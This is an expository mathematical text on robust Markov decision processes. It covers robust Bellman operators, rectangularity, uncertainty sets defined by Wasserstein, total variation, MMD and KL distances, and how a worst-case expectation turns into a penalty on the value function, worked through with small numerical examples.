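# Robust Bellman operators under Wasserstein and integral probability metric uncertainty, and the penalties they place on value functions

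## Decisions under an uncertain transition model: the robust Bellman backup

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions, each of which earns a reward now and affects the odds of what happens next. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s, at first mostly to manage inventories, and reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error) builds on the same model. The classical theory assumes that the decision maker knows the odds. A robust MDP instead uses a set of possible odds and rates each decision by the worst odds in the set. The central tool is the robust Bellman operator, which computes this worst-case rating one step at a time. For a large family of sets, the worst case equals, or is bounded by, the ordinary expected value minus a penalty that grows with how sharply value changes from one state to another.

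### States, rewards and the ordinary backup

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P$, which gives the probability distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ of the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is the Markov property. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

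The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a decision maker who starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The value of a state equals the reward there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of wherever the process lands:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side can also be evaluated for a guess $V$ that is not the value function of any policy. This evaluation is called a Bellman backup. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the backup used to find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one.

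A machine is either working or broken, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$. A working machine can run fast, which earns 33 and breaks it with probability 0.2, or slow, which earns 29 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing for one period and then works again. Suppose we guess values of 60 for working and 30 for broken. The backup gives $33+\tfrac12(0.8\times 60+0.2\times 30)=60$ for running fast, $29+\tfrac12\times 60=59$ for running slow, and $\tfrac12\times 60=30$ for the repair period. Taking the better action when the machine works reproduces the guess, so (60, 30) is the optimal value function. The best policy is to run fast, which is worth one more than running slow.

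### Why the kernel may be wrong

The breakdown rate of 0.2 must be estimated from data. An operator who logged four breakdowns in twenty fast periods would arrive at it, but a true rate of 0.4 is only a little over two standard errors away. At 0.4, always running fast is worth 55 from the working state and always running slow is worth 58, so an estimation error of ordinary size reverses the decision.

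Two 2005 articles founded the modern treatment of uncertain transition models. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, called estimation errors a limiting factor in applying MDPs to real problems, and Iyengar (2005) set out to systematically reduce the sensitivity of optimal policies to such errors. A simulator's transition model can also be wrong, even without sampling error. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, list a mobile robot's mass, friction, sensor noise and floor terrain as things a simulator may get wrong. A policy trained only in the simulator can do much worse on the real robot.

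Write $P_0$ for the nominal kernel, the one that comes from the data or the simulator. An uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ is a set of kernels, usually centred on $P_0$, that the modeller regards as plausible; many papers call it an ambiguity set. The usual recipe admits every law within some radius $\delta$ of the nominal one, under a chosen distance between probability laws. The robust problem is then

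$$\sup_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is usually read as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy, and an adversary, often called "nature", sees it and picks the most damaging kernel in the set. The adversary is only a device for obtaining a guarantee. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) states that if a data-driven set contains the true kernel with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy earns, under the true kernel, no less than its computed worst case. This holds because whenever the true kernel is in the set, the infimum of the return over the set cannot exceed the true return.

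### Rectangularity

Dynamic programming requires a restriction on how the adversary's choices in different states relate to one another, and nothing so far imposes one. A set is state-action rectangular if it is a product $\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}$, so that the adversary picks a law for each state-action pair independently from that pair's own set. It is state rectangular if $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$, so that picks in different states are independent but the laws for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. The term comes from the economists Epstein and Schneider, who studied decision makers with several prior beliefs. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the technical report behind the 2005 article, describes rectangularity as a form of independence in which the adversary's choice now does not limit its later choices.

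If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, dynamic programming can give a value below the true worst case. Suppose that, under a fixed policy, a process passes two checkpoints. It earns 1 at the first with probability $p$ and 1 at the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is a single unknown number between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the expected total is $p+(1-p)=1$ for every $p$, so the worst case is 1. Dynamic programming works backwards and chooses the worst $p$ at each checkpoint separately. At the second checkpoint it chooses $p=1$, which gives a value of 0, and at the first it chooses $p=0$, which gives $0+0=0$. This result is too low because every kernel in the set has the same $p$ at both checkpoints.

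Coupling can also make the best action in one state depend on the chance of starting in another, as an example of Grand-Clément's shows. Two states share the parameter $p$, and only the first reward counts. In state $s_0$ the sensible action earns $1-p$ on average. In state $s_1$ a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns $2p-1$. If the process certainly starts in $s_1$, the adversary sets $p=0$ and the safe action is the only optimal choice. Now suppose a fair coin decides the start. A high $p$ lowers the reward in $s_0$, but a low $p$ lowers the risky action's reward in $s_1$, so the adversary cannot do both. A decision maker who plays safe and risky with equal probability in $s_1$ has an expected reward of 1/4 whatever $p$ is, while one who always plays safe is guaranteed only 0. Dynamic programming relies on there being one rule per state that is best from every start, and no such rule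 exists here.

Grand-Clément, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, shows that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard when the set is convex but not rectangular. The proof encodes the search for a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour of a network that visits each node once and returns home. Each node is a state, and the home node gives a reward of 1. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the edges, but the probabilities into each node must also sum to one. This condition couples the probabilities at different states, so the set is not rectangular. The adversary minimises the return by keeping the process away from home for as long as possible. With $n$ nodes, the minimum return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality exactly when a tour exists.

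Rectangularity removes these problems. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed convex set, the robust backup yields the optimal worst-case return for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is state rectangular.

Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. Real uncertainty often comes from a few physical parameters that act everywhere at once. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, give the examples of a robot arm with unknown joint friction and an inventory system with one unknown rate of demand. A rectangular adversary may set the friction high in one position and low in the next, which wouldn't happen in a real arm. The rectangular worst case is still a valid lower bound on the coupled one, but it can be loose. In the checkpoint example, the rectangular value is 0 and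 the coupled value is 1. Iyengar conceded that the assumption is not always appropriate and is especially troublesome over an infinite horizon, though much less so if the decision maker sticks to stationary policies, which use the same rule at every time step.

In an early paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguished an adversary who chooses the transition kernel once from one who may change it at every step. A fixed kernel is the better statistical model, since the data normally come from a process that does not change, but the resulting game looked hard to solve. They solved the time-varying game and showed that the two games have the same value in the discounted infinite-horizon problem. Over a finite horizon, the gap between their values shrinks geometrically, at rate $\gamma$, as the horizon grows.

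### The robust operator and its contraction property

With a state-action rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator for a fixed policy is

$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big],$$

and the operator for the optimum is

$$(TV)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

The robust backup differs from the ordinary one only by the infimum. (Nilim and El Ghaoui minimise costs, so in their papers the worst case is a maximum.) If the set is only state rectangular, the adversary chooses the transition laws for all actions in a state jointly. The infimum is then taken outside the sum over actions, and the decision maker maximises over probabilities of actions instead of single actions.

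Both operators are monotone, meaning that $V\le W$ in every state implies $TV\le TW$ in every state, and both are contractions with factor $\gamma$ in the sup norm $\|V\|_\infty=\sup_s|V(s)|$. The proof is short. Take bounded functions $V$ and $W$ and a number $m\ge 0$ with $V\le W+m$ everywhere. For any probability law $p$,

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p(s')W(s')+m,$$

because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The inequality survives an infimum over any set of laws. Multiply by $\gamma$, add the reward, and average or maximise over actions, and the result is $TV\le TW+\gamma m$. Setting $m=0$ gives monotonicity. Setting $m=\|V-W\|_\infty$, and then exchanging $V$ and $W$, gives

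$$\|TV-TW\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|V-W\|_\infty.$$

The argument requires every member of the set to be a probability law. If the adversary could assign negative weights, the displayed inequality might fail. The argument does not use a distance, convexity, or rectangularity, and it carries over to the joint infimum of the state-rectangular case.

If rewards are bounded, Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that exactly one bounded function $V^*$ satisfies $TV^*=V^*$, and that repeated backups from any bounded starting guess converge to it. This procedure is value iteration, and its error after $k$ backups is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. It can stop when one more backup would change $V$ by at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, because $V$ is then within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$, and a policy that picks the maximising action for $V$ falls short of the optimum by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.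 On a continuous state space, the backup of a measurable function must also be measurable, which continuity conditions on rewards and kernels usually ensure.

Return to the machine, and let the breakdown rate of a fast run lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A working machine is worth at least as much as a broken one throughout, so the adversary picks 0.4. Starting from zero, value iteration gives:

| Backups | Nominal: working | Nominal: broken | Robust: working | Robust: broken |
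|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 53.13 | 23.1 | 51.75 | 22.75 |
| Limit | 60 | 30 | 58 | 29 |

The largest robust error falls from 58 to 29, 12.5, and then 6.25, at least halving with each backup, as $\gamma=1/2$ requires. The first backup assigns no value to the future, so running fast is better even in the worst case. From the second backup on, running slow is the robust choice. If the nominal rate is correct, this choice lowers the value by 2 out of 60.

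The robust Bellman backup has a fixed point even for a coupled set, so convergence is no evidence that the limit is the true worst-case value. The checkpoint calculation, for example, converges to the wrong value, 0. Li and colleagues also note that the fixed point and the true worst-case value can differ for general sets. For a closed state-action rectangular set, Grand-Clément shows that they agree and that some stationary policy with a single action per state is optimal from every starting state. For a state-rectangular set, his result also requires convexity, and the optimal policy may have to randomise. In one of his examples, with two states and two actions, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73.

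Convexity of the uncertainty set matters because without it a decision maker may be able to learn from past transitions. Suppose one action always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the decision maker doesn't know which is which and must choose every second period. A good state gives a reward of 1. The best stationary policy tosses a coin each time and, at $\gamma=0.9$, has an expected discounted return of about 2.37. A policy with memory tosses a coin only for the first choice, observes the resulting state and chooses correctly from then on, which raises the return to about 4.29. Convexity adds every mixture of the two possibilities to the set, including a kernel under which both actions lead to the good state half the time and memory gives no advantage.

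### The inner infimum

Everything in the robust backup is routine except one term, which Nilim and El Ghaoui call the inner problem:

$$\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s').$$

In the two-state machine example, probability can move in only one harmful direction, so the infimum is simply the nominal expectation minus 0.2 times the gap between the two values. With $n$ states, the adversary chooses a vector of $n$ probabilities. The worst vector depends on $V$, so the minimization must be solved again for every state-action pair at every backup.

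The difficulty of the inner problem depends on the uncertainty set. For sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduced the inner problem to minimising a convex function of one variable. Bisection solves it in a number of steps proportional to $n\log(v_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, where $v_{\max}$ bounds the value function and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy. An ordinary expectation already takes about $n$ steps, so their claim that robustness requires practically no extra computation is fair.

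That holds when a computer can list the states. In large problems it cannot, and the learner has only samples of the next state, all drawn from $P_0$. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the nominal expectation, but the adversary uses a different distribution, which the simulator never samples. Zhou and colleagues find each of the common uncertainty sets impractical at this scale. Divergence-based sets require a separate auxiliary variable for every state, and sets that mix the nominal distribution with an arbitrary one require the minimum of $V$ over the whole state space. A robust backup is usable in large problems only if the infimum can be computed from $V$ and samples of the nominal kernel.

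## Distances between transition laws defined by test functions

The inner problem compares the expectations of one function, $V$, under different laws of the next state. An integral probability metric (IPM) measures the distance between two laws in the same way, but with a whole class $\mathcal F$ of test functions in place of $V$:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_\mu f-\mathbb E_\nu f\big|.$$

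Two laws are close if every function in the class has nearly the same average under both. The uncertainty set for a state-action pair $(s,a)$ is the ball of all laws $q$ with $d_{\mathcal F}(q,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\delta$.

Alfred Müller coined the name "integral probability metric" (IPM) in 1997, and Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, restate his main results. Every IPM is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Adding negatives, weighted averages or constant shifts of test functions to $\mathcal F$ leaves every distance unchanged. A constant shift, for example, changes the expectation under every law by the same amount. We can therefore take $\mathcal F$ to be convex and symmetric, meaning that it contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. The absolute value in the definition is then redundant,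 as Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) point out in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*.

In a small example, the states 0, 1 and 2 lie on a line, with distance $|i-j|$ between states $i$ and $j$. The nominal law is $p=(0.2,0.5,0.3)$ and the value function is $V=(0,1,3)$, so the nominal expectation of $V$ is 1.4. The near law $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ differs from $p$ by shifting 0.1 of probability from state 2 to state 1, which lowers the expectation to 1.2. The far law $(0.3,0.5,0.2)$ shifts the same amount from state 2 to state 0, which lowers it to 1.1.

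### Wasserstein distances

A transport plan, or coupling, between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a joint distribution of two states $X$ and $Y$ in which $X$ has law $\mu$ and $Y$ has law $\nu$. It specifies how much probability to carry from each state to each other state. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf_{\text{plans}}\mathbb E\big[d(X,Y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

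Here $p$ is an exponent, not the nominal law. With $p=1$, the near law is at distance $0.1\times 1=0.1$ and the far law at distance $0.1\times 2=0.2$. With $p=2$, distances are squared, so one move of length 2 adds more to the total than two moves of length 1. The optimal plan for the far law therefore moves mass 0.1 from state 2 to state 1 and the same amount from state 1 to state 0. The total squared distance, weighted by mass, is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for a direct move from state 2 to state 0, and $W_2$ is about 0.45.

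This definition contains no test functions. They come from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem, by which

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\big(\mathbb E_\mu f-\mathbb E_\nu f\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of a change in $f$ to the distance between the two states. The proof in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of worst-case optimisation over sets of probability laws, has an economic reading. Suppose the owner of a pile of sand shaped like $\nu$ wants a pile shaped like $\mu$. A shipper offers to buy sand at $y$ for a unit price $g(y)$ and to sell it back at $x$ for $f(x)$. The owner accepts only if $f(x)-g(y)\le d(x,y)$ for every pair, since otherwise it would be cheaper to move some of the sand without the shipper. Kantorovich's general theorem equates the shipper's highest possible profit with the owner's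 lowest possible transport cost.

For $p=1$, the two price functions can be taken to be equal. Given $g$, the highest selling price the owner will accept is $f(x)=\inf_y[g(y)+d(x,y)]$. By the triangle inequality, each function inside the infimum has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in $x$, so $f$ does too. Given this $f$, the lowest buying price that satisfies the constraint is $\sup_x[f(x)-d(x,y)]$, which equals $f(y)$ because of the Lipschitz bound. So $g=f$, and the shipper's profit is the difference between two expectations of $f$. In the example, $f(i)=i$ yields gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, which match the transport costs above, so those plans were the cheapest.

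The collapse depends on the triangle inequality, which $d^p$ generally violates when $p>1$. A direct check shows that no other choice of test functions could rescue these cases. In any IPM, replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ with $\nu$ shrinks every expectation gap by the factor $\varepsilon$, so

$$d_{\mathcal F}\big(\mu,(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon\nu\big)=\varepsilon\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu).$$

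Now let $\mu$ put all its probability on state 0 and $\nu$ all of it on state 1. For $W_p$, the left side is $\varepsilon^{1/p}$, not $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $W_2$ is 0.1. Without the root, the triangle inequality fails, because the squared distance from state 0 to state 2 is 4, while the squared distances for the two steps along the way are 1 each. Among the $W_p$, only $W_1$ is an IPM. It provides conservative bounds for the others, since $W_p\ge W_1$ and so every $W_p$ ball lies inside the $W_1$ ball of the same radius.

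### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws assign to the same event. In the example it is 0.1 for both the near law and the far law, because it does not depend on how far probability moves.

The obvious test functions for total variation are indicators, which equal 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere. A much larger class gives the same distance, namely all functions whose range (the maximum minus the minimum) is at most 1. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), who use IPMs to compare transition laws in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, cite Müller's proof that this is the largest class that does so. Total variation is also the special case of $W_1$ in which any two different states are exactly 1 apart, because a function then has Lipschitz constant at most 1 precisely when its range is at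 most 1.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues define total variation distance using all test functions with values between $-1$ and 1. These functions have a range of up to 2, so the resulting distance is twice the one used here. A radius of 0.1 in their convention corresponds to 0.05 in this one.

### Kernels and linear features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses test functions built from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two states are. This kernel is unrelated to a transition kernel. It must be symmetric, and $\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_jk(x_i,x_j)$ must be non-negative for every finite list of states $x_i$ and weights $\beta_i$. On the line, $k(i,j)=2^{-|i-j|}$ meets both conditions. It equals 1 for identical states, 1/2 for neighbours and 1/4 for states two steps apart.

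For a fixed $x$, the function $k(x,\cdot)$ is a bump centred on $x$. Weighted sums of bumps, $f=\sum_i\beta_ik(x_i,\cdot)$, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of $k$. The squared norm of such a sum is

$$\|f\|_k^2=\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_jk(x_i,x_j),$$

which explains why the double sum must not be negative. In the matching inner product, $\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle=f(x)$, so taking the inner product with a bump reads off the value of $f$ at its centre. Averaging over $x$ then yields $\mathbb E_\mu f=\langle f,m_\mu\rangle$, where the mean embedding $m_\mu=\mathbb E_\mu[k(X,\cdot)]$ is the average bump under $\mu$.

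MMD is the IPM whose test functions have norm at most 1. The largest inner product of a vector with a member of the unit ball is the vector's own norm, so the supremum has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\mu,\nu)^2=\|m_\mu-m_\nu\|_k^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y)+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y').$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $\nu$, so computing MMD requires only averages of kernel values. With the kernel $2^{-|i-j|}$, the near law is at distance 0.100 from $p$ and the far law is at distance 0.122. MMD therefore depends on how far probability moves, but much less than $W_1$ does.

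Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, use MMD balls in dynamic programming. For each state and action, they estimate the mean embedding of the next state from logged transitions. Their uncertainty set contains every law whose embedding lies within a chosen distance of the estimate, to allow for finite-sample error.

A simpler class suits large problems in which the value function is a weighted sum of features, $V_w(s)=w^\top\psi(s)$. Zhou and colleagues use as test functions all weighted sums $\xi^\top\psi(s)$ whose weight vector $\xi$ has length at most 1. With Euclidean length, this class is the unit ball of the RKHS with kernel $\psi(x)^\top\psi(y)$, so the distance is again an MMD. It equals the length of the difference between the average feature vectors under the two laws. The first feature is the constant 1, whose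 weight is the bias, and it does not affect the distance because its average is 1 under both laws.

### The gauge of a value function

The gauge of $V$ is the smallest factor by which $\mathcal F$ must be scaled to contain $V$, up to an additive constant:

$$\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)=\inf\{\lambda\ge 0:\ V-c\in\lambda\mathcal F\ \text{for some constant } c\}.$$

The gauge $\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$ measures how sharply $V$ varies, in the sense set by the test class $\mathcal F$. Over a ball of radius $\delta$, the expectation of $V$ can fall by at most $\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$, because $V$ is a constant plus $\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$ times a test function, and no test function's expectation can fall by more than $\delta$.

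| Distance | Gauge of $V$ | Value for $V=(0,1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | Lipschitz constant | 2 |
| Total variation | range, $\max V-\min V$ | 3 |
| MMD with $k(i,j)=2^{-\lvert i-j\rvert}$ | smallest kernel norm of $V-c$ over constants $c$ | about 2.53 |
| Linear class with features $1, i, i^2$ | length of the weights without the bias | about 0.71 |

The Lipschitz constant is 2 because $V$ rises by 2 between the neighbouring states 1 and 2, its steepest step. The range is $3-0=3$. On a finite state space, the kernel norm satisfies $\|V\|_k^2=V^\top K^{-1}V$, where $K$ is the matrix with entries $k(i,j)$. The norm of $V$ is about 3.11, and subtracting the constant that minimises the norm reduces it to 2.53. For the linear class, $V(i)=\tfrac12 i+\tfrac12 i^2$, so the weight vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has length $1/\sqrt2$.

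We cannot rank the four distances by caution from these numbers alone, because each gauge multiplies a radius $\delta$ measured in that distance's own units. Under the other convention for total variation, for example, the gauge is 1.5 instead of 3, but the radius of any given ball is twice as large, so the product is the same.

The gauge should use the largest class that generates the distance. If $\mathcal F$ contained only the indicators and their negatives, the distance would still be total variation, but the gauge of $V=(0,1,3)$ would be infinite, because $V$ takes three different values and a multiple of a test function plus a constant would take at most two.

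The gauge is finite only if the class of test functions suits the value function. A value function that behaves like the square root of wealth is infinitely steep at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. For problems with such risk-averse utilities, Kern and colleagues use the Hölder class, in which a test function may change by at most $d(x,y)^\alpha$ between $x$ and $y$, with $0<\alpha\le 1$. This is equivalent to using $W_1$ with $d^\alpha$ as the distance between states. With $\alpha=1/2$, the gauge of the square root is 1.

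### A larger class makes a smaller ball

Each test function in $\mathcal F$ constrains the adversary, who must keep the function's expectation within $\delta$ of its nominal value. Adding functions to $\mathcal F$ never decreases the distance between two laws, as Chen and colleagues restate from Müller, so a ball of given radius shrinks or stays the same. The gauge of $V$ also falls or stays the same, because a larger class needs no more scaling to contain $V$.

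In the example, different states are at least 1 apart, so every function with a range of at most 1 also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The test class for $W_1$ therefore contains the one for total variation. The gauge falls from 3 for total variation to 2 for $W_1$, and with $\delta=0.1$, the far law is in the total variation ball but not in the $W_1$ ball.

The inclusion can reverse if the units change. If neighbouring states were 0.1 apart instead of 1, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 could vary by at most 0.2 over the whole line, and the class for $W_1$ would be the smaller one. The Lipschitz constant of $V$ would rise to 20. The $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 would be larger, since moving all the probability one step would give a $W_1$ distance of only 0.1. To keep the original ball, the modeller would have to reduce the radius to 0.01, and the product of radius and gauge would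 again be 0.2.

If $\mathcal F$ contains all measurable functions, the distance between any two different laws is infinite, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues show, so every ball contains only the nominal law and every gauge is zero. If $\mathcal F$ contains only constants, all laws are at distance zero from one another, and any nonconstant value function has an infinite gauge. Useful classes lie between these extremes. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, build theirs from the losses of the decisions under consideration.

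A small class of test functions may give only a pseudo-metric, under which two different laws can be at distance zero. Kern and colleagues state the condition for a true metric, which is that any two different laws must give some test function different expectations. The classes for $W_1$ and total variation meet this condition. MMD meets it only for some kernels, called characteristic.

Suppose the only features in the three-state example are the constant and the position $i$. The distance between two laws is then the difference between their mean positions. The law $(0,0.9,0.1)$ has mean 1.1, the same as $p$, so every ball around $p$ contains it, even one of radius zero. Yet its $W_1$ distance from $p$ is 0.4, and the expectation of $V$ is 1.2 under this law, compared with 1.4 under $p$. The gauge of $V$ is infinite because $V$ is not a linear function of position.

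Large problems allow a much larger set of such laws. With 10,000 states and 64 features including the bias, equal feature averages impose only 63 conditions on a law that has 9,999 free probabilities. A single backup is unaffected if $V$ is a combination of the features, because $V$ then has the same expectation under all the laws at distance zero. If the features can't represent $V$, however, a finite penalty computed from their fitted weights does not bound the worst case of $V$ itself.

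### Why Kullback-Leibler sets behave differently

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a law $\mu$ from the nominal law $\nu$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\nu)=\sum_s\mu(s)\log\frac{\mu(s)}{\nu(s)},$$

and it is infinite if $\mu$ gives positive probability to a state that has probability zero under $\nu$. A KL ball of any finite radius can therefore reweight the next states that the nominal law allows, but it cannot add new ones. If the nominal transition is deterministic, there is nothing to reweight, and the ball contains only the nominal law.

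Suppose again that a machine may break when it runs fast, and that the operator has logged twenty fast periods with no breakdown. The estimated breakdown rate is zero. A true rate of 14% would produce such a log about one time in twenty, yet no KL ball around the estimate contains a law with any chance of a breakdown. Chen and colleagues note that researchers test many reinforcement learning algorithms on deterministic simulated robots. A KL set around a deterministic simulator's transitions also provides no robustness, however large its radius.

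A Wasserstein ball around a deterministic transition to state $z$ contains other laws as soon as the radius is positive and other states are close enough. There is only one possible transport plan, which carries all the probability from $z$, so

$$W_1(\mu,\delta_z)=\mathbb E_\mu\,d(X,z),$$

where $\delta_z$ is the law that puts probability 1 on $z$. The ball consists of all laws whose average distance from $z$ is at most the radius. If the simulator moves a robot to a certain point and the radius is 1 cm, the adversary may shift the landing point by 1 cm every time, or by 10 cm one time in ten.

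The KL divergence is a $\phi$-divergence, which averages a convex function $\phi$ of the ratio between two probabilities. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, transition laws in a $\phi$-divergence ball can never reach new states if $\phi$ grows faster than linearly, as it does for the KL and Pearson $\chi^2$ divergences. Laws in a total variation ball can reach new states unless the modeller separately forbids it, so Fang and colleagues are too general when they describe the restriction as a property of $\phi$-divergence balls. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial $\phi$-divergence that is also an IPM.

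Reversing the two arguments of the KL divergence also removes the restriction. Around a deterministic transition to $z$, the condition $\mathrm{KL}(\delta_z,\mu)\le\delta$ means $\mu(z)\ge e^{-\delta}$. With $\delta=0.1$, the adversary may move about 9.5% of the probability anywhere. Both this set and a total variation ball treat a landing point 1 cm away the same as one on the other side of the room.

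The KL restriction is reasonable when the modeller knows which next states are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. KL sets also don't require a distance between states, which helps when the states are categories such as types of fault. But for a robot's position or a stock level, small model errors usually lead to nearby states that the nominal law may have ruled out, and a Wasserstein ball includes laws that allow them.

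## How a worst-case expectation becomes a penalty on the value function

Fix one state and one action, and let $p$ be the nominal law of the next state. The worst-case expectation is the smallest value of $\mathbb E_qV$ over laws $q$ with $d_{\mathcal F}(q,p)\le\delta$. Subtracting $\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$ from the nominal expectation $\mathbb E_pV$ gives a lower bound on the worst case and takes much less computation than searching over laws. Whether the bound is exact depends on where $p$ puts its probability.

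### A lower bound that needs no conditions

Because $V$ is a constant plus $\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$ times a test function, no law in the ball can lower its expectation by more than $\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$:

$$\inf_{d_{\mathcal F}(q,p)\le\delta}\mathbb E_qV\ \ge\ \mathbb E_pV-\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V).$$

This argument requires a finite gauge but makes no other assumptions about the nominal law, the state space or the shape of $V$. The bound can be loose because the argument doesn't use the fact that probabilities are non-negative.

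Multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding the reward gives the penalised backup, which is never larger than the robust backup $TV$. If a bounded function $W$ is a fixed point of the penalised backup, then $W\le TW$. Since $T$ is monotone, $W\le TW\le T^2W\le\dots$, and this sequence converges to the robust value function. So $W$ is a lower bound on the robust value function, though it may be a loose one.

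### The exact dual

A better bound comes from applying the same inequality to a different function. Let $g$ be a minorant of $V$, meaning that $g\le V$ in every state. Then for every law $q$ in the ball

$$\mathbb E_qV\ \ge\ \mathbb E_qg\ \ge\ \mathbb E_pg-\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(g).$$

The first inequality does require non-negative probabilities. Lowering $V$ to $g$ costs something in expectation, but if $g$ varies less sharply than $V$, the penalty falls too. Under mild conditions, the best such trade gives the exact worst case:

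$$\inf_{d_{\mathcal F}(q,p)\le\delta}\mathbb E_qV\ =\ \sup_{g\le V}\Big\{\mathbb E_pg-\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(g)\Big\}.$$

The simple penalty is the choice $g=V$.

The proof of equality starts from a Lagrangian, which replaces the adversary's constraint with a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit by which $q$ exceeds the radius. For a symmetric test class, $\lambda\,d_{\mathcal F}(q,p)$ is the largest value of $\mathbb E_pg-\mathbb E_qg$ over functions $g$ with gauge at most $\lambda$. The price and the test function therefore merge into one function $g$, and the adversary's problem becomes

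$$\inf_q\ \sup_g\ \Big\{\mathbb E_pg-\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(g)+\mathbb E_q[V-g]\Big\},$$

where $q$ now ranges over all laws. If $q$ lies in the ball, no $g$ can push the expression above $\mathbb E_qV$, and $g=0$ reaches that value. If $q$ lies outside, some test function has an expectation gap above $\delta$, and scaling it up drives the supremum to infinity. The adversary therefore stays in the ball.

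We now exchange the infimum and the supremum. For a fixed $g$, the adversary puts all the probability where $V-g$ is smallest, so the last term becomes $\inf_s[V(s)-g(s)]$. Adding this constant to $g$ shifts it as high as possible while keeping it at or below $V$. The shift doesn't change the gauge, so we obtain the dual above.

A minimax theorem justifies the exchange. The expression is linear in $q$ and concave in $g$, and the laws form a convex set. The theorem also requires that set to be compact and the expression to be lower semicontinuous in $q$, meaning that its value cannot jump upward in the limit. With finitely many states, both conditions hold automatically. On a compact metric space, they hold if the test functions are continuous and $V$ is lower semicontinuous.

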